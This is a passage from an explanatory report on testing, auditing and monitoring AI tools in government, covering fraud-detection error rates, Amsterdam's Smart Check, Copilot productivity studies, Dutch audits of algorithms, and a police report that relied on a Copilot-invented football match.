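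The agency can reduce the harm without improving the software. If officials ask for documents before they stop any payment, an honest claimant may lose only an afternoon looking for bank statements. The agency could also set the system to flag fewer claims. If it then flagged 60% of the fraudulent claims and 1% of the honest ones, it would find 400 fewer frauds but wrongly flag 3,920 fewer honest people, and 55% of its flags would be right before review.

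### The comparison with officials who lack the system

Even if most of the suspects in a process that uses AI are honest, officials without AI may do no better. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of Amsterdam's investigations into welfare applications find no wrongdoing. If caseworkers at the agency in the example had a similar record, its 42% would not be unusual.

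The right comparison is therefore with what the agency would do without the system. Liu and colleagues use Johnson and Zhang's term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for this. Without a model, an office usually relies on a mix of priority rules and personal judgement, which has its own errors and biases. The agency should also consider other uses for the money. In the example, spending €200,000 on a clearer application form might prevent more wrong payments.

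Amsterdam made this comparison when it developed Smart Check, a model meant to replace the caseworkers who choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city tested the first version and, unusually, its caseworkers for bias.

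The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities at almost double the rate of people with Western ones, and wrongly flagged men more often than women. Caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Replacing the caseworkers with this version of the model would have shifted false suspicion from one group to another. Testing only the model for bias would have shown its faults, but not that the existing process was unfair to other people.

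Comparing results before and after a system is introduced is less reliable than random assignment, because other things change at the same time. New Jersey introduced an algorithmic risk assessment for defendants awaiting trial in 2017, and pretrial detention has since fallen by 67%. Liu and colleagues warn that it is hard to separate the effects of such tools from the effects of wider reforms to prosecution. Random assignment, as in the Colorado child protection trial, avoids this problem because other reforms affect both groups equally.

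### Outcomes that nobody observes

An agency usually learns that a claim was fraudulent only if someone investigates it. In the example, the system misses 400 frauds and the reviewers drop another 160. In the agency's records, these 560 claims look just like honest ones.

Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives two examples from other public services. Courts can observe whether a defendant would commit a new offence before trial only if a judge releases him. A child welfare agency sees some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only in cases it has decided to investigate.

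*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the problem as Y = Z × Y*. For a fraud detector, Y* is 1 if a claim is fraudulent and 0 if it is honest, Z is 1 if someone investigated the claim and 0 if nobody did, and Y is what the agency records. When nobody investigates, Y is 0 even if the claim is fraudulent, so a careless analyst would count it as honest.

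Statisticians can correct for this under two conditions. Among claims that look alike in the data, the investigated ones must be fraudulent as often as the rest, and every kind of claim must have some chance of being investigated. The first condition fails if caseworkers choose claims to investigate based on something they don't record, such as a hesitant answer on the phone.

Suppose 1,000 claims look identical in the data, and caseworkers investigated 200 of them and found that 40 were fraudulent. If they chose the 200 at random, about 20% of all 1,000 are probably fraudulent. If they chose on hunches, the other 800 might all be honest or all be fraudulent, so the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 84%. An agency that wants a narrower range has to make assumptions about how good the hunches were, or collect more data.

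Amsterdam trained Smart Check on about 3,400 earlier investigations of people officials had selected. Such a model repeats those officials' biases and has little chance of learning to recognise a type of fraud that none of them thought to look for.

The obvious way to find missed fraud is to check a random sample of the claims that the system did not flag, but the sample must be large when fraud is rare. In the example, a sample of 1,000 unflagged claims would contain about four frauds, too few to tell whether the system misses 100 frauds or 900. A sample of 5,000 would contain about 21, which narrows the estimate to between roughly 240 and 600. At ten minutes each, the 5,000 checks would take 833 hours, almost as long as reviewing all the flagged claims. A careful fraudster might also get past a ten-minute check.

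Random checks also burden people nobody has reason to suspect. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every welfare applicant at home. Visiting everyone largely avoids the problem of unobserved outcomes, but it seriously intrudes on privacy. Checking the documents of a random sample of a few thousand people is much less intrusive, and without such a sample an agency can't reliably estimate how much fraud its system misses.

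### Why a good test result goes out of date

A test measures how a system performs on particular cases, under the rules and working conditions of the time, so its results can change even when the software does not. Suppose the fraud detector deters so many people that fraud falls from 2% to 1% of claims. It still flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones, but the share of its flags that are correct falls from 25% to 14%, so a larger share of the people under suspicion are innocent.

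The reviewers' performance can also change, which a test of the software alone would not show. If a growing backlog makes them hurry, they might clear 30% of the wrong flags instead of 60%. That would leave 3,430 honest people under suspicion after review instead of 1,960, and only about 30% of the remaining flags would be right.

Rules also change. If parliament decided that a guest who stays for less than three months no longer counts as part of a household, a model trained on older decisions would keep flagging claims involving such guests until someone retrained it. Fraudsters may learn which answers attract attention. A language model's provider may replace the version the agency tested with one that summarises files differently.

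Many agencies can't build their own models, so they buy models that suppliers developed on other populations. Liu and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospitals that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

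Smart Check showed bias even though Amsterdam had built it for its own residents. After the first bias tests, the developers reweighted the training data until the model was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The city then piloted it on real applications from April to July 2023. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the Pulitzer Center reports that this led the city to scrap the system. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use but still states that it can judge which applications need investigation better than staff can. The city last changed that entry in September 2025, two years after it stopped using the model.

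### How many minutes Copilot saves

Governments expect large savings from AI. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026), a British minister cited an analysis that estimated potential gains of up to £45 billion a year, including up to £36 billion from simplifying and automating services. Evaluations of tools that officials already use suggest smaller and less certain gains.

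For the UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, twelve public bodies gave 20,000 employees a licence for Microsoft's AI assistant, which can write emails and summarise documents and meetings. The headline saving of 26 minutes per person per day was the employees' own estimate, and the experiment had no formal comparison group.

The Department for Work and Pensions, one of the twelve bodies, later ran a better study. *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 staff with a licence and 2,535 without one. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day, and staff with a licence were also more satisfied with their jobs and the quality of their work.

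The estimate of 19 minutes depends heavily on one statistical adjustment. It was between 10 and 12 minutes when the analysts adjusted for grade, age, job and similar characteristics, and rose to 19 when they also adjusted for people's interest in AI. The department says enthusiasts spend longer on some tasks anyway, so a comparison that ignores enthusiasm hides part of the benefit. This is possible, but the survey asked about interest in AI only after people had used Copilot for months. Those who found it useful may have remembered being keener than they were, which could distort the adjusted estimate.

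It is also unclear what the 19 minutes measure. The department averaged the time people spent on eight kinds of task, and its estimates for these tasks range from 9 minutes for meeting summaries to 26 for searching for information. The estimates average 19 minutes but add up to more than two and a half hours a day, whereas only 30% of users said that Copilot saved them over an hour.

The study was not randomised, had no measurements from before the trial and relied on what staff reported. It also covered only central office staff, so it does not show whether Copilot would help a caseworker in a jobcentre. Most users spent the time they saved on other work, but nobody measured whether claimants got quicker or more accurate decisions as a result.

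The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 Copilot licences and asked the holders to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long it would have taken without it. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) analysed 300 diaries and counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the person had not used the output or had done the task only because Copilot was available.

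This correction cut the average saving on a data analysis task from 2 hours to 0.6, and on summarising research from 1.6 hours to 0.8. Generating images went from saving 1.5 hours to losing half an hour. Drafting documents held up best, with a saving of 1.3 hours. But Microsoft's records show that the average licence holder used Copilot only slightly more than once per working day, which limits the total time saved.

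The department also watched eleven people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and had another analyst mark the results without knowing who had used it. People with Copilot summarised reports in under 13 minutes, compared with almost 42 for the others, and their summaries were more accurate. They also finished presentation slides almost 8 minutes faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy while the others scored 5. In data analysis they were both slower and less accurate. With so few people, differences in individual skill could explain any of these results. But the slides illustrate why time saved is a poor measure on its own, since someone keeping a diary would record them as a saving despite their inaccuracy.

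The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, although it had collected little data on this. Colleagues without a licence had not noticed any improvement either.

### What benchmarks for AI agents leave out

An agency considering an AI agent to process claims may look first at its benchmark scores. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets buyers compare systems. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,304 papers on benchmarks for agents based on language models and found none that met all its criteria for government use.

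The criteria for benchmarking AI agents in government come from research on public administration. A benchmark should test whole processes in which later steps depend on earlier ones, because that is how offices work. An agent that gets each of five steps right 95% of the time completes all five correctly in only 77% of cases, if its errors are independent. The tasks should be realistic and either come from the public sector or be subject to similar legal demands. Benchmarks should also report what the agent costs to run and whether it treats different groups fairly.

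Only 20.7% of the papers reported cost, 1.9% reported any measure of fairness, and only one reported both. Only eight benchmarks tested a whole process specific to the public sector, in fields such as court work, logistics and security. A housing office could therefore find an agent with an excellent score and not know what each claim would cost to process, or whether the agent makes more mistakes with applicants who write poor English.

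Rystrøm and colleagues used a language model to classify the papers and compared its answers with their own for 54 of them. The two often disagreed about whether a benchmark tested a whole process, with the model identifying such benchmarks in 27% of these papers and the researchers in only 9%. Since the model identified them more often than the researchers did, its errors are unlikely to have caused the review to miss many suitable benchmarks. But the search covered only papers found with the keywords "LLM", "benchmark" and "agent", so it could have missed tests that agencies or companies run privately.

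A benchmark without a fairness measure can still be useful. It may test whether an agent can fill in a form or follow a required format, which are skills any office needs. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest treating each missing criterion as a limit on what a score can show. The housing office could use such scores to choose two or three agents and run them on its own closed files. It could then compare the agents with its caseworkers on cost per correct award and on errors for each group of claimants.

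## How inspection, audit and monitoring work

A housing office that tests an AI tool on closed files learns how well the tool handled those files. It has to keep checking to know whether the tool still works a year later and whether caseworkers notice its mistakes. Monitoring is the continuous collection and review of data on a system in use. An audit is a periodic, structured examination against stated criteria. An inspection is an examination by a body with the power to enter premises, question staff and demand records, often after a complaint or failure.

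Many people use "audit" more loosely. *Algorithmic audit*, by the DRCF, a forum of UK digital regulators, uses the word for anything from checking governance documents to inspecting a system's inner workings, even when researchers do this on their own initiative. The narrower meanings are more useful here because inspection, audit and monitoring each tend to miss problems that the others find.

| | Monitoring | Audit | Inspection |
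|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | At intervals | Often after a complaint or failure |
| Who does it | Usually the agency's own staff | Internal auditors or an independent audit office | An outside regulator or inspectorate |
| Powers | Whatever managers allow | Access to records; can recommend changes | Can compel evidence and sometimes order changes |
| Good at finding | Sudden changes and frequent errors | Missing tests, unclear duties, weak controls | What happened in a disputed case |
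| Tends to miss | Faults the agency never thought to measure | Faults that begin after the auditor leaves | Faults nobody complains about |

In the housing office, a monthly check could show that the AI summaries omit more and more letters from third parties. An auditor might find that nobody was assigned to check for omissions. An inspector following up the man's complaint could demand emails to find out whether managers had known about the omissions. But most claimants never learn that a summary left something out, so few will complain.

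*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) makes a similar division and gives the example of an AI system that transcribes what applicants say and rates their suitability. The transcription makes more errors for some applicants than for others. The person handling an application can ignore the rating and make their own judgment. People who oversee the whole system can warn the person handling the application or stop the rating module, and a compliance team can also propose ways to make it fairer.

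### What the agency logs

Everyone who checks a system depends on its records. Piernot warns in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that organisations often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or thresholds that shaped a result.

The retrieved documents are easy to overlook when keeping records. When a file is long, a search program may first choose which pages the language model reads. If the summary omits a landlord's letter on page 31, either the search program never passed the letter to the model or the model read it and left it out. These faults need different fixes, and the office can't tell which one occurred without a log of the retrieved pages.

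To monitor its caseworkers as well, the office needs to record when each one opened the file and the summary, what she decided, and whether anyone later corrected the decision. It should tell staff that it collects this data and limit who can see it.

Auditing an AI system requires a record of changes to it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) proposes that US agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system they rely on in making rules or deciding cases. The dossier would include test results, a monitoring plan, the names of those responsible, and a log of every retraining or change of data source with the reason for it. If omissions in a system's summaries doubled in May, an auditor with a record of changes could see that someone had shortened the instruction for the summaries in April.

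### Thresholds that raise an alarm

An agency has to decide in advance which results are bad enough to require action. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommends doing this by setting an acceptable range for two kinds of drift. Data drift is a change in the cases that come in, such as a sudden rise in claims from students. Model drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the outcomes the model predicts. GAO also advises checking more often where conditions change quickly or errors do more harm. A system that detects fraudulent emails needs more frequent checks than one that recognizes everyday objects, because the senders adapt while the objects' appearance hardly changes.

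A lower threshold for investigating catches more problems but causes more false alarms. Suppose the summaries omitted something important in 3% of files when the office tested the tool, and the office now checks 400 random files a month. It should expect to find about 12 files with omissions. If it investigates whenever it finds 20 or more, it will have a false alarm about once every four years. If the true rate doubles to 6%, the office has an 83% chance of noticing in the first month. A threshold of 16 raises that chance to 97%, but leads to nearly two false alarms a year. An office whose mistakes can cause people to lose their homes should probably accept the extra false alarms.

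The law mostly leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to the organisations involved. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) analyses 37 UK and EU documents that set expectations for government AI. The EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand, but doesn't specify what the thresholds should be. A British testing framework gives an example threshold that requires reviewers to find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. That might be enough for a tool that drafts internal emails, but it would let a benefit office use a tool that produces almost one unacceptable summary in five.

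Yorke also found that the UK documents seldom specify what should happen after a failed check. A check is of little use if nobody has to act on a failure, so the office should write down who investigates, how quickly, and when they must switch the tool off.

### Sampling cases and deciding them afresh

Since few claimants complain, the office has to draw cases at random and have someone decide them again from the original file, without seeing the AI output or the first decision. If the two decisions differ, a third person can settle which is right.

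A simple random sample may contain too few of the cases that cause trouble. If an office handles 10,000 files a month and 500 contain a letter from a third party, a sample of 400 will include only about 20 of those. The office could instead draw 200 files with such a letter and 200 without. If it finds serious omissions in 30 of the first group (15%) and 4 of the second (2%), the estimated overall rate is about 2.7%, because only 5% of all files contain letters. Dividing the 34 files with omissions by the 400 sampled would wrongly give 8.5%, more than three times that rate.

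If the system is a language model, the office should also run the same file through it more than once. Yorke had OpenAI's older model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British Prime Minister into 21 policy topics. In five runs with identical settings, 65 questions changed topic at least once. Yorke then compared eight reasonable set-ups, which varied the instructions and the answer format, among other things. Their accuracy against human coders' labels ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on the set-up. An agency that looked only at accuracy would miss that the choice of set-up could change the result in many individual cases.

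Agreement between the set-ups did not prove them right either. For 191 questions, all eight gave the same label and the human coders gave another. Sometimes both answers were defensible. One MP had asked for help for a women's refuge in financial trouble. The coders filed the question under law and crime, while three set-ups filed it under social welfare. Housing files contain borderline cases too, so the people who decide those cases afresh should record when more than one outcome would have been lawful.

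Yorke's experiment also showed how an agency can improve its figures without improving its system. When Yorke dropped every question on which the set-ups disagreed, the default set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels had changed. An auditor who sees a high score should ask which cases the agency left out.

Many agencies plan to send only uncertain outputs to a person for review. Yorke tested a rule that flagged any answer with a confidence score below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the answers, depending on the set-up. Part of this difference may have arisen because the software sometimes read the score before the model had reached its final answer. An agency could easily make the same mistake and believe that people were reviewing the doubtful cases when almost none reached them. It can check for this by also sampling outputs that the rule does not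 flag.

### Monitoring the officials

Managers often look at the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that an official rejects. A caseworker who has approved 200 recommendations in a row may or may not be missing errors, depending on how often the system is wrong.

Suppose a conscientious caseworker catches half of the wrong recommendations and never rejects a right one. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, she overrides 5% of them on average, and the chance that she overrides none in 200 cases is 0.95^200, or about 0.004%. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance of no overrides is about 90%. These figures assume that errors occur independently.

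| Recommendations that are wrong | Chance of no override in 200 cases if she catches half the errors | The same chance if she approves everything unread |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.004% | 100% |
| 1% | 37% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 100% |

If the system makes many errors, 200 approvals in a row almost prove that the caseworker is catching fewer than half of them, but if it is very accurate, the same run is little evidence of how well she checks. The office therefore has to know the system's error rate, from its sample of cases decided afresh, before it can interpret her override rate.

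A healthy-looking override rate can also mislead. Suppose 20 of 200 recommendations are wrong, and a conscientious caseworker corrects about 10 of them. A colleague who rejects every twentieth recommendation without reading anything also overrides 10, but on average only one of those was wrong, so the colleague leaves 19 errors in place and adds 9 new ones.

The housing office can distinguish between the two by planting errors in some files. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using X-ray machines that insert pictures of weapons into images of real luggage. If the office plants 20 such files, made from closed cases, a caseworker who usually catches half of the errors has about a one in a million chance of missing them all.

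Twenty files are too few for a precise score, since the same caseworker might well catch anywhere from 6 to 14. The office can use them to spot someone who catches almost no errors, but it should combine the results of many caseworkers before concluding that one kind of error is hard to see. It should plant different kinds of error, including summaries that apply the wrong legal test, since Beck and colleagues' participants missed most errors that required knowledge of the rules. Some test files should contain correct recommendations that look odd, to show whether caseworkers reject too many. The office must remove every test file before a letter goes out to a real person.

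### Random audits of officials' responses

Caputo proposes random audits of how officials respond to AI recommendations. The auditor would look for excessive agreement, such as approvals made faster than anyone could check the recommendations. Agencies could also track override rates. If an official never overrides the system, or seems to override it at random, Caputo would treat that as evidence that there is no meaningful human oversight. Officials would have to give their own reasons for the highest-stakes decisions.

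Random selection is a good idea because officials can't predict which cases an auditor will choose and the results represent the whole caseload. Checking how quickly officials work through files takes little effort, and the results are hard to dispute, since nobody can read a forty-page file in 30 seconds. But this check catches only the crudest failures, because an official can leave a file open while she does something else. If a whole team works too fast, the auditor should look first at the manager who set the caseload. GAO already tells auditors, in its framework, to collect assessments of how the work is divided between people and the AI system.

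Caputo's inference from override rates is too strong when the AI system is accurate. At an error rate of 0.1%, nine out of ten conscientious officials would have no overrides in 200 cases, so an agency that treated this as evidence against them would mostly accuse people who had done nothing wrong. Random audits of real cases would not show whether an official was conscientious either, because 200 cases would usually contain no errors. The proposal would work much better with planted test cases and a fresh decision on each audited file.

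If officials had to give reasons for accepting an AI recommendation as well as for rejecting one, they would no longer save effort by agreeing with it. But an official can ask a chatbot to write her reasons, so the auditor should compare them with the original file.

### What an auditor asks for

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK wrote a joint guide to auditing machine-learned systems, which AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* (2020) dates to November 2020. According to the German audit office (Bundesrechnungshof) page *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, the guide was the first of its kind to be agreed internationally, and the five offices based it partly on their own pilot audits. They updated it in 2023.

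In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Beckstrom explains the guide from the Norwegian office's point of view. Many of the questions could apply to any project, such as whether the agency had a clear goal and whether it can maintain the model once the consultants have left. An auditor should also ask whether the agency tested the model on the data used to build it, because a model can do well on cases it has already seen and badly on new ones. If the agency chose a model that is hard to understand, it should be able to explain why, and the auditor can train a simpler one to see whether it does as well. If the documentation is good, an auditor with enough technical knowledge can also rebuild the model and compare the results.

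The guide dates from before government offices widely used language models. The UK's National Audit Office, which helped write it, said in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that it was not yet coming across many machine-learned systems in decision-making. A later guide by six audit offices, included in Yorke's documents, recommends running the same prompt several times.

GAO's framework, published in June 2021, cites the five offices' guide. Its four parts cover governance, data, performance and monitoring, and for each practice it lists questions to ask, documents to collect and people to interview. To check performance, for example, auditors collect the model, its code and the test plans, run test cases through the model, and try to reproduce the reported accuracy. They also compare results for different groups of people.

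This framework already contains much of what others now recommend, including monitoring plans, limits on drift and records of corrective action. All three reappear in some form in Caputo's proposed dossier. GAO still promotes the framework. *Artificial intelligence*, a GAO page on its current work, suggests that the framework could help the Department of Veterans Affairs use AI.

An audit should also cover what happens before and after the model runs. *AI Auditing* (2024), a checklist published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), warns that a model can perform well on its own and still cause harm as part of a larger process. A perfect summary, for instance, won't help a claimant if the office scanned only half of his file.

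### Nine Dutch algorithms

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) published *Algoritmes getoetst*, its audit of nine algorithms in use across government. The Court chose algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses and a high risk of misuse, and it covered different policy areas and technical types. Because it looked for risky cases, the results can't show how common problems with algorithms are across government.

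The Court had developed its criteria a year earlier because the government had none. They cover governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT controls, and ethical principles apply to all four. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any important point.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Met the criteria? | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps assess medical fitness to drive | Yes | |
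| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to addresses | Yes | |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments to check | Yes | |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses claims for COVID-19 business support | No | IT controls |
| Benefits department | Assesses housing benefit claims | No | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension claims | No | IT controls |
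| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | No | No bias checks or privacy assessment |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | No | Unclear duties after outsourcing |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photos | No | Could not check the supplier's algorithm |

All three algorithms that passed were technically simple, and both complex ones, used for crime prediction and passport photos, failed. The office responsible for the photos had outsourced the software without clear agreements on how it should work. It could not tell whether the algorithm still did its job or treated some people's photos unfairly. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data, so someone without permission might have changed one or the other.

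Most of the organisations did not check for bias and often lacked the expertise to do so. The Court also found that some assumed everything was fine if no error messages appeared. But a program can lose a claim without reporting an error. The simple remedy is to compare the cases that went in with the cases that came out.

The audit mainly examined whether the organisations had controlled their risks. The Court did not reassess a sample of claims, so an algorithm could pass the audit and still produce wrong decisions. For the COVID-19 support, the agency approved low-risk claims automatically and officials considered the rest. The agency used past experience to improve the algorithm, but had not analysed the differences between what businesses claimed and what they received. It was therefore unclear whether the agency had approved and rejected the right claims.

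### Newer audits

The Netherlands Court of Audit returned to the subject two years later in *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). Seventy organisations told the Court that they were using or had used 433 AI systems, 167 of which were still experiments. The organisations said they had not weighed the risks of more than half the systems against the benefits. Only 5% of the systems appeared in the public Algorithm Register. The Court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk.

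The largest recent audit is the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) by EUROSAI, the association of European audit offices. Israel's audit office coordinated the work, which ran from May 2024 to December 2025, covered twelve countries and used more than 92 questions. All twelve countries reported having a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines, and fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget. Many reported that AI had raised productivity. However, the countries did not consistently monitor and evaluate their projects, and their performance indicators often focused on efficiency at the expense of service quality, accuracy and risk.

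The EUROSAI audit measured how well governments had prepared for AI and did not test individual systems. The audit offices could not get answers to every question, and they had to group open-ended answers from very different administrations under common headings. The results are good evidence that monitoring is patchy, but they don't show how often a particular system in Latvia or Italy makes mistakes.

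### What an inspector can compel

An audit office can usually demand records from a public body, but it can only recommend changes. Regulators and inspectorates often have stronger powers. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand information, gain access to personal data and premises, and ban an organisation from processing the data. A ban on processing claimants' data with an AI tool would force a benefit office to stop using the tool.

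The AI Act will also let supervisory authorities demand documentation and order a company to correct a dangerous system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. People can complain to the authorities and, for some high-risk uses, ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision. Since the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, nobody knows how forcefully the authorities will use these powers against other parts of the state.

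Even an inspector with strong powers can only seize records that exist. If the office never logged which pages the model read, searching the premises won't reveal them. An inspector who starts from a single complaint may also explain that case well but learn little about others. For example, the police inspectorate that looked into how an English force came to rely on an invented football match was examining one disputed decision. An inspector who finds an omitted letter should therefore order a random sample of other files to see whether the omission was an isolated mistake.

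### Objections to all this checking

A fair criticism of AI audits is that auditors lack the skills. Every country in the EUROSAI audit reported a shortage of AI experts, and audit offices must compete for them with companies that pay far more. Beckstrom argues that much of an audit needs no deep technical knowledge, and the Dutch results support this. An auditor with no data science training can discover that nobody knows who can change the software. Testing a model for bias does require a data scientist, but several audit offices can share a team of specialists, much as the five offices shared the work on their guide.

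Auditors find it harder to get access when a supplier keeps its model secret, but they can still test the tool on closed files or ask to see the evidence in confidence. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes remote attestation, in which a computer produces cryptographic evidence of the software it ran. An auditor could use this evidence to confirm that a public body had used the approved model for every applicant, without seeing the model. According to the paper, this would not show that the model was fair or that the people reviewing its results were competent.

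Checking also takes up time that the AI was supposed to save. If deciding a file afresh takes 15 minutes, checking 400 files a month takes 100 hours. An office that handles 10,000 files a month and saves five minutes on each gains about 833 hours, so the checks use up 12% of the gain. The sample does not have to grow with the caseload, so checks take a smaller share of the time saved in a large agency. An office with 1,000 files a month would save only 83 hours, which is less than the checks take. It could share its tests with other offices that use the same tool on similar files, or check fewer files and accept that it will notice problems later. If neither is acceptable, it may be better off without the tool.

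Officials who know that someone is counting their overrides may reject good recommendations to look diligent, much as the freelancers in Almog's study took less of the AI's advice when an evaluator could see how often they followed it. Offices should therefore stop rewarding overrides. If they score caseworkers on test files instead, a needless rejection counts as an error just as a careless approval does, so nobody gains by disagreeing for show. Managers should also respond to the first poor results with training or a smaller caseload. Otherwise caseworkers will put their effort into recognising the test files.

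The most serious objection is that an audit may change nothing. After the Dutch audit, the minister for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on their shortcomings, but the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". Finland's Information Management Board can't force an agency to act on its evaluations. Recommendations can still have an effect. In a reply to parliament published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government announced a framework for using algorithms, to be based partly on the Court's criteria. But the figures from 2024 suggest that many organisations still hadn't taken the basic step of weighing the risks.

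Caputo would give audits legal force through the courts. If an agency had tested and monitored its system properly and an independent auditor had confirmed this, judges would presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable. Claimants could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed. Judges would be more sceptical of agencies without such audits.

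This would give agencies a strong reason to invest in audits, but it could hurt claimants if the audit covered only paperwork. The man with the housing claim could hardly afford an expert to find the flaw in a well-documented system. Courts should grant the presumption only if the auditor has re-decided a random sample of real cases and tested whether officials catch planted errors. An agency can also bind itself before any court gets involved, by publishing the error rate at which it will suspend the tool and requiring the agency's head to give public reasons for switching it back on.

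## Three failures and who answered for them

Investigators have examined in detail how officials in England, Australia and the Netherlands came to act on wrong outputs from software. An English police force used information that a chatbot had made up in its case for banning football supporters. The Australian government used a simple but unlawful calculation to demand that people repay benefits. Dutch tax officials used a risk score in their campaign against benefit fraud, and the campaign ruined thousands of innocent families. For each case, this section covers what the software produced, whether officials stayed objective, which check caught the error and who bore the consequences.

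### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no Maccabi supporters in the ground. Birmingham's safety advisory group, which includes the city council, the police and other bodies, had decided on 16 October that Maccabi should get no tickets. The council was formally responsible for the decision, but the group had relied mainly on advice from West Midlands Police.

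After ministers criticised the ban, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider it, and the force supplied a written report. According to the report, Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023. That match never took place, and Microsoft Copilot had generated the false reference to it.

Guildford (2026), then the chief constable, described in a letter to MPs how the match got into the report. An intelligence manager ran the Copilot search on 5 September and emailed the result to the silver commander, the officer in charge of the tactical plan. The silver commander noted it in his plan, and the intelligence manager repeated it at a planning meeting on 17 September. The false match circulated for almost seven weeks, even though a police football officer had searched Google on the same subject.

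The report contained many other errors. Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, sent the Home Secretary his preliminary views in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). He gave eight examples of errors. One was the match, and the other seven concerned disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
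|---|---|
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave the number as 1,200, and the force's own records put it at about 2,000 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver, and people damaged other taxis |
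| Hundreds of fans were involved in tearing down Palestinian flags | Official Dutch reports record three incidents with flags |
| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

There was serious disorder in Amsterdam, and some Maccabi fans did target Muslims and pro-Palestinian people. But almost all of the errors made the fans look more dangerous than they were, whereas some random errors would have made them look less dangerous. Cooke concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. He thought it had influenced both the recommendation and how forcefully officers presented it, which left the group little choice but to agree.

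The force also gave too little weight to contrary evidence. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, describes reliable intelligence from early September that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. The advisory group heard far more about the danger from the visiting fans than about the danger to them. Officers did not consult Birmingham's Jewish community until after the decision, although a representative of a national Jewish security charity had warned them that he did not speak for the community. They asked only the Dutch police about Maccabi's supporters, not the police in other countries where the club had played more recently.

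The officers clearly failed to be objective in the sense of deciding on good evidence. Whether they were impartial is still in question. Cooke found no sign that antisemitism or political interference had influenced individual officers, but he stressed that he was inspecting a police force, not investigating anyone's conduct. The Home Affairs Committee also found no evidence of antisemitic motives, though it could not rule out that political pressure had played a part.

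### How much Copilot mattered

The invented match probably had little effect on the ban. Removing it from the report would hardly weaken the argument, since it gave only an opponent and a date. The group had also decided on the ban eight days before it received the report, after oral briefings that Cooke considered largely accurate.

However, the match was already in the silver commander's plan when the force recommended the ban, and Cooke assumed that the commanders had the inaccuracies in mind at the time. The written report also mattered, because the group's chair had promised "a wholly fresh consideration" on 24 October, and the ban stayed in place.

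The Home Affairs Committee also saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. The gold commander, who was in overall charge of the operation, included some of this material in a letter to the group on 10 October, before the decision. This is much more serious than the match, because the force's view of events in Amsterdam was the "tipping point" for the ban. The committee does not specify which claims came from Copilot, so it is impossible to calculate the AI's share of the errors.

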